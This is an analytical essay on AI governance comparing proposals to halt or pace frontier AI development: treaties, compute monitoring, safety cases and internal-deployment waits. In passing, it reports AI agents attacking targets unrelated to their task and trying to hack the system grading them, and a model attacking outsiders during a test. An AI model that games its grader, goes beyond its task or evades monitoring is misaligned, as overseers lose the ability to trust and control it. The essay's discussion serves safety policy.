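MIRI staff have drafted a detailed plan for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The plan starts from the weakness of property verification. Nobody can predict with any certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training, so nobody can yet judge whether a model satisfies a rule that permits only aligned ones. One wrong judgement about a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than people at every cognitive task, might be impossible to correct. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that governments impose strict safeguards against far smaller risks.

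Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training with more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could still use existing models.

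Supporters of a halt also argue that stopping AI is easier to verify than regulating it. If a treaty allows some large training runs, the two governments have to agree on which ones are safe, and each has a reason to favour tests that its own models pass. A ban avoids that dispute, and a strict enough ban would also give more warning of a breach. A country that keeps its chips and models can leave a treaty and improve a model within months or even days, whereas Scher and colleagues think rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. They would still leave existing chips in place, as a compromise with what governments might accept.

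They reject waiting for clearer warning signs because, once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains such models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, has also called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

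### Showing that each system is safe

The case for relying on property checks is that misalignment is a property of the system, so a limit on a developer's compute can let a deceptive model through and block a safe one. The Venice statement's signatories, like Dalrymple and colleagues, would therefore put the burden of proof on the developer. Development could continue where somebody can show that a system is safe, but the developer couldn't release a model if nobody can tell whether it is.

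Westover (2026) describes and opposes a popular version of this idea in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Under this version, a company must make a safety case before it deploys a model. If outside auditors find the case unconvincing, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* proposed an earlier scheme in which failed tests for dangerous capabilities would trigger a pause across companies.

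A developer can't test a model before training it, so a safety case made at that stage has to use other evidence, such as how smaller models behave after similar training and how well the developer could contain the new model.

### Slowing down while the tests improve

A compromise is to use conduct checks to gain time to develop better property checks. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for two reasons. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He also cites an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system grading them.

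The plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, those countries' governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian states. The evaluators would do both kinds of verification, checking whether each company keeps its commitments and helping to assess the alignment of its models and training methods.

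Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world. Today's models can teach researchers much more about misalignment, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and building it safely is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

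Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that a safe path needs: making new capabilities safe, judging how risky they are, and restraining development when necessary. Property checks mainly help with judging risk, and conduct checks with restraining development, which is why supporters of pacing want both. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

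The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a more ambitious staged plan, Plan A. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters. Scher and colleagues also suggest phasing in their halt, starting with transparency measures, so the two camps could agree on the first steps.

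### A careful developer with a misaligned model

If a developer follows every rule and reports honestly, but its model has a dangerous disposition that nobody has noticed, a conduct check would find nothing wrong. Only a study of the model could reveal the problem, and the developer could then retrain, restrict or withhold the model. Mythos 5 came close to this case before July 2026.

A halt would help without anyone having to detect a problem in the model, because the developer would never have trained it. This is the main advantage of a halt over the alternatives, but it doesn't apply to models that already exist.

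Slowing down helps only if the developer uses the time to find the problem. By the earlier calculation, raising an audit's success rate from 58% to 86.6% would cut the chance that a clean result hides a dangerous aim from 4.5% to 1.5%, so a year spent developing the better audit would help a lot. Repeating the weaker audit for a year might change very little, because it would probably keep missing the same aims.

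### A warning that the developer ignores

A company might instead see a clear warning in its own tests and release the model anyway, because a rival is about to release its own. The property check has worked, but nobody outside the company knows the result. An embedded evaluator or a whistleblower could reveal it. A regulator could then block the release if the law allowed it. Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block both releases and internal use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports this power but expects disputed judgement calls because risk assessment is so immature.

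*Pacing the Frontier*, which AI company employees signed, describes intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that an outside group found Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls to slow down. Stopping one company leaves its rivals under the same pressure, so Alaga and Schuett's shared pause makes more sense here than a promise by a single developer.

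If a bad result can stop a release, companies also have an incentive to avoid tests likely to produce one. Westover gives cyberattack exercises as an example. A conduct check can reduce this problem by confirming that the company ran all the tests it was supposed to run.

### A dangerous model inside the company

Testing before release comes too late if a company has already spent months using the model to write software, supervise other models or design its successor. Outsiders may not know the model exists.

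annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule aimed at this gap. A developer would file the hash of each new version of a model with an auditor, and could use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days afterwards. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90. It would apply once any version of a new model was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The developer could go on training the model in the meantime, because a ban on that would encourage developers to save fewer versions for testing.

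The hash can't rule out that staff are using a version the developer never filed. An auditor would need records of the company's computing to check that. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job on their chips, including who ran it and which model it used, and to publish audited totals of the compute spent on each kind of research. A job running an unfiled model should appear in the log, unless the company falsified the log or hid some of its chips.

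Both kinds of check are necessary here. The records can reveal forbidden use, and the wait gives testers time to find out whether the model is dangerous. If they find a problem, the company can fix it before staff come to depend on the model. But annawang notes that some problems take a long time to surface, such as those in long tasks or among many models working together. Westover adds that someone could steal a model that the company is keeping out of use. Testing also carries some risk, since a model can attack outsiders during an exercise, as Mythos 5 did.

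### An undeclared project

Property checks can't reveal a secret project, because nobody can test a model without knowing it exists, but chip tracking, intelligence or a whistleblower might. Under MIRI's agreement, credible concerns could lead to an inspection within 24 hours. If a project was moving towards superintelligence, the response could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. MIRI acknowledges that a state might gamble on finishing before others could stop it. These measures also seem much more practical against a small country that imports its chips than against the United States or China.

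The time available for a response can shrink during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* explains that compute keeps growing while the permitted frontier stays fixed, so a secret project needs less time to catch up. Suppose a hidden site has 100,000 chips like the H100, running at 40% utilisation, and the most capable permitted model took 10^27 operations to train. The site could perform that many operations in about 290 days. If its chips became four times as fast during the pause, it would need only 72 days. A government that takes 100 days to confirm its suspicions and act would be in time at the start of the pause, but too late once the chips had improved that much.

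According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, faster responses and cheaper monitoring would extend how long such an agreement can hold. Verified safety commitments could also extend it.

### A dangerous model below the compute threshold

Rules that begin at a compute threshold exempt smaller training runs, so a dangerous model trained with little compute might go uninspected and untested. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the model under the invented rule, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, would take only 10^26 a year later and no longer exceed the limit.

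This is why MIRI's agreement restricts research as well as chips. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need about five years to train a model with 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation. After three years of algorithmic progress at the estimated rate, they could train an equally capable model in 67 days. A single discovery could shorten the time further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

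Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. However, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* leaves open exactly which research to prohibit. Two governments could disagree about that as easily as about which models are safe. This weakens the claim that a halt avoids such disputes.

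Property checks would help if the rules covered every model above some level of capability, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Someone would still have to find the model before testing it. Under MIRI's agreement, a technical body could then lower the compute threshold. The change would take effect immediately and last 30 days unless the governing council objected. It would restrict later training, but no government could recall every copy of a model whose weights were already public.

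### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data. According to the announcement, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. No incident prompted it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

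Auditors with access to Anthropic's computing records could probably verify this delay, and if Anthropic keeps to it, the company would get the best possible result on a conduct check. Yet in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland, who reported this estimate for the group, thinks it is slightly too low. Even so, each week of delay postpones dangerous capabilities by perhaps half a day, because Anthropic's other research and development continues.

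Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training. Amodei suggests a law could require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence. The table also includes Lifland's estimates and Larsen and Dean's estimate for a cap on the share of compute that companies may spend on making AI more capable.

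| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
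| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Rapid self-accelerating progress in AI | About 1 year |

Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. The estimates come from the same source and are very uncertain. Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait also assume that it applies throughout the period of rapid progress. But even if the true effects were twice as large, a 14-day wait would fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop.

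The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next model better aligned or harder to steal, the risk could fall by more than the estimate suggests. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley points out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. An auditor could confirm that move too, but property checks would be needed to find out whether it made the next model better aligned.

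### Does a pause only postpone the danger?

A pause doesn't make any model safer unless people use it to learn something. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI development and later resume in a worse position. This could happen, for example, if rivals caught up or spare chips accumulated while alignment research stood still.

The reply is that researchers would still have today's models to study. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk but might also be too short, so they want an agreement that could last for decades. Some developers hope to shorten the work by having AI systems do alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both trustworthy and capable enough to solve the problem. Checking that they were trustworthy would require the tests of disposition that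 are missing now.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks nobody is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI doing some of the research. If Lifland is right, the delays in the table would be useful mainly as time to negotiate a longer delay. Larsen and Dean say much the same about their own cap, which they think most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

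### When could development resume?

An agreement to halt also needs conditions for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, established agreement that alignment methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. The alignment conditions are claims about AI systems and the methods for shaping them, so inspectors couldn't check them by counting chips. A halt therefore only postpones the need for property verification.

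Supporters of a halt can answer that it should come before reliable tests, because if the tests never arrive, the halt continues, whereas without a halt developers would build the system anyway. This is a strong answer if the halt lasts, but maintaining it may become harder each year as chips and algorithms improve.

A fixed end date would be easier to verify. The START nuclear treaty, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) uses as a comparison, was due to last 15 years. But reaching the date wouldn't show that anyone had solved the problem, and Plan A's restart in 2040 would have the same weakness if it depended only on the date.

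People also disagree about whether development would ever restart after a pause. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that today's progress depends on investment, that a pause would probably end the boom, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) calls a very long stop unlikely, because people would not forget about a technology with such large benefits. Investors might well withdraw for some years, but that would be a much smaller loss than never developing the technology.

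### Can a clean test make things worse?

A weak test can be worse than no test if it persuades people to release a model they would otherwise have held back. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors who strictly required such a case would reject every such model, and the requirement would amount to a halt. Under commercial pressure, they might instead accept weak arguments, and companies would continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

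Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a similar doubt about Amodei's belief that the right choices can make the risks very small. He objects that Amodei asserts this more than argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doesn't expect careful operation to be enough for superintelligence.

A regulator could limit false confidence by blocking a model's release after one serious test failure, but never approving release on clean test results alone. It would then need some other basis for approval, such as proof that the model isn't capable of serious harm. No such basis may exist yet for the most capable models, so this approach would also come close to halting their release.

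Westover also objects that, even with perfect tests, a company that waits until a test shows danger may be unable to slow down quickly enough, or may have too little time left to negotiate with its rivals. If the company slowed down early, at some sacrifice, its promises would also be more believable.

### Who would control the monitoring?

Monitoring gives power to whoever runs it, and MIRI's agreement would begin with an executive council of only two members, the United States and China. The agreement's limit of 16 chips could also affect universities and small companies that don't plan to build anything dangerous.

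Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these measures, but they think the alternative concentrates power more. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control it. They suggest limiting the risk of abuse through multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency. The comparison is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is decades away would see a definite loss of freedom now in exchange for protection from a distant danger.

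Voluntary pacing gives power to companies instead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Embedded evaluators only partly reduce the problem if the company chooses them and can dismiss them. Property checks need less surveillance of people, but whoever sets the pass mark decides which companies may release their models. Westover warns that because safety cases are complicated and have no agreed standard, auditors could favour some companies over others.

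### Where the positions really part

Much of the dispute depends on how soon researchers can reliably measure a model's disposition. If they can do it within a year or two, slowing down would make sense, because the delay would give them time to develop reliable tests. If it takes decades, requiring developers to prove safety would either halt development or become a formality, and modest delays would achieve little. Amodei is closer to the first view, and Scher and colleagues to the second. The record so far favours caution, since newer models have become better at recognising tests while auditors have still missed serious tendencies.

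The dispute also depends on whether rivals would accept inspection. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If alignment takes many years, as Lifland expects, the United States can't gain enough time by slowing down unilaterally, and only an agreement with China would provide it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic limits would slow China a little too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. The United States would therefore lose less of its lead by slowing down, but the lead is unlikely to grow by years.

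Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was concerned enough to agree to a halt, though they expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger. Their plan would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to chips, which is a lot to ask of two military rivals. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites nuclear arms control as a reason for hope, because verification let countries cooperate without relying on trust alone. But inspections can end even after rivals have accepted them. Russia later suspended its participation in a successor to START, accusing the United States of breaking the agreement.

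Governments can prepare for inspection before deciding whether to use it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States develop verification measures through its existing AI dialogue with China. This would be useful under any of the three approaches, but there may be little time for it. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts that a president will have to make critical decisions in a hurry, with whatever tools exist by then, because there won't be several years to build a technical bureaucracy.

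In the worst case, dispositions stay unmeasurable for many years and rivals refuse inspection. Lifland would then resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. Developers would then continue building models without a reliable way to tell whether they were aligned.
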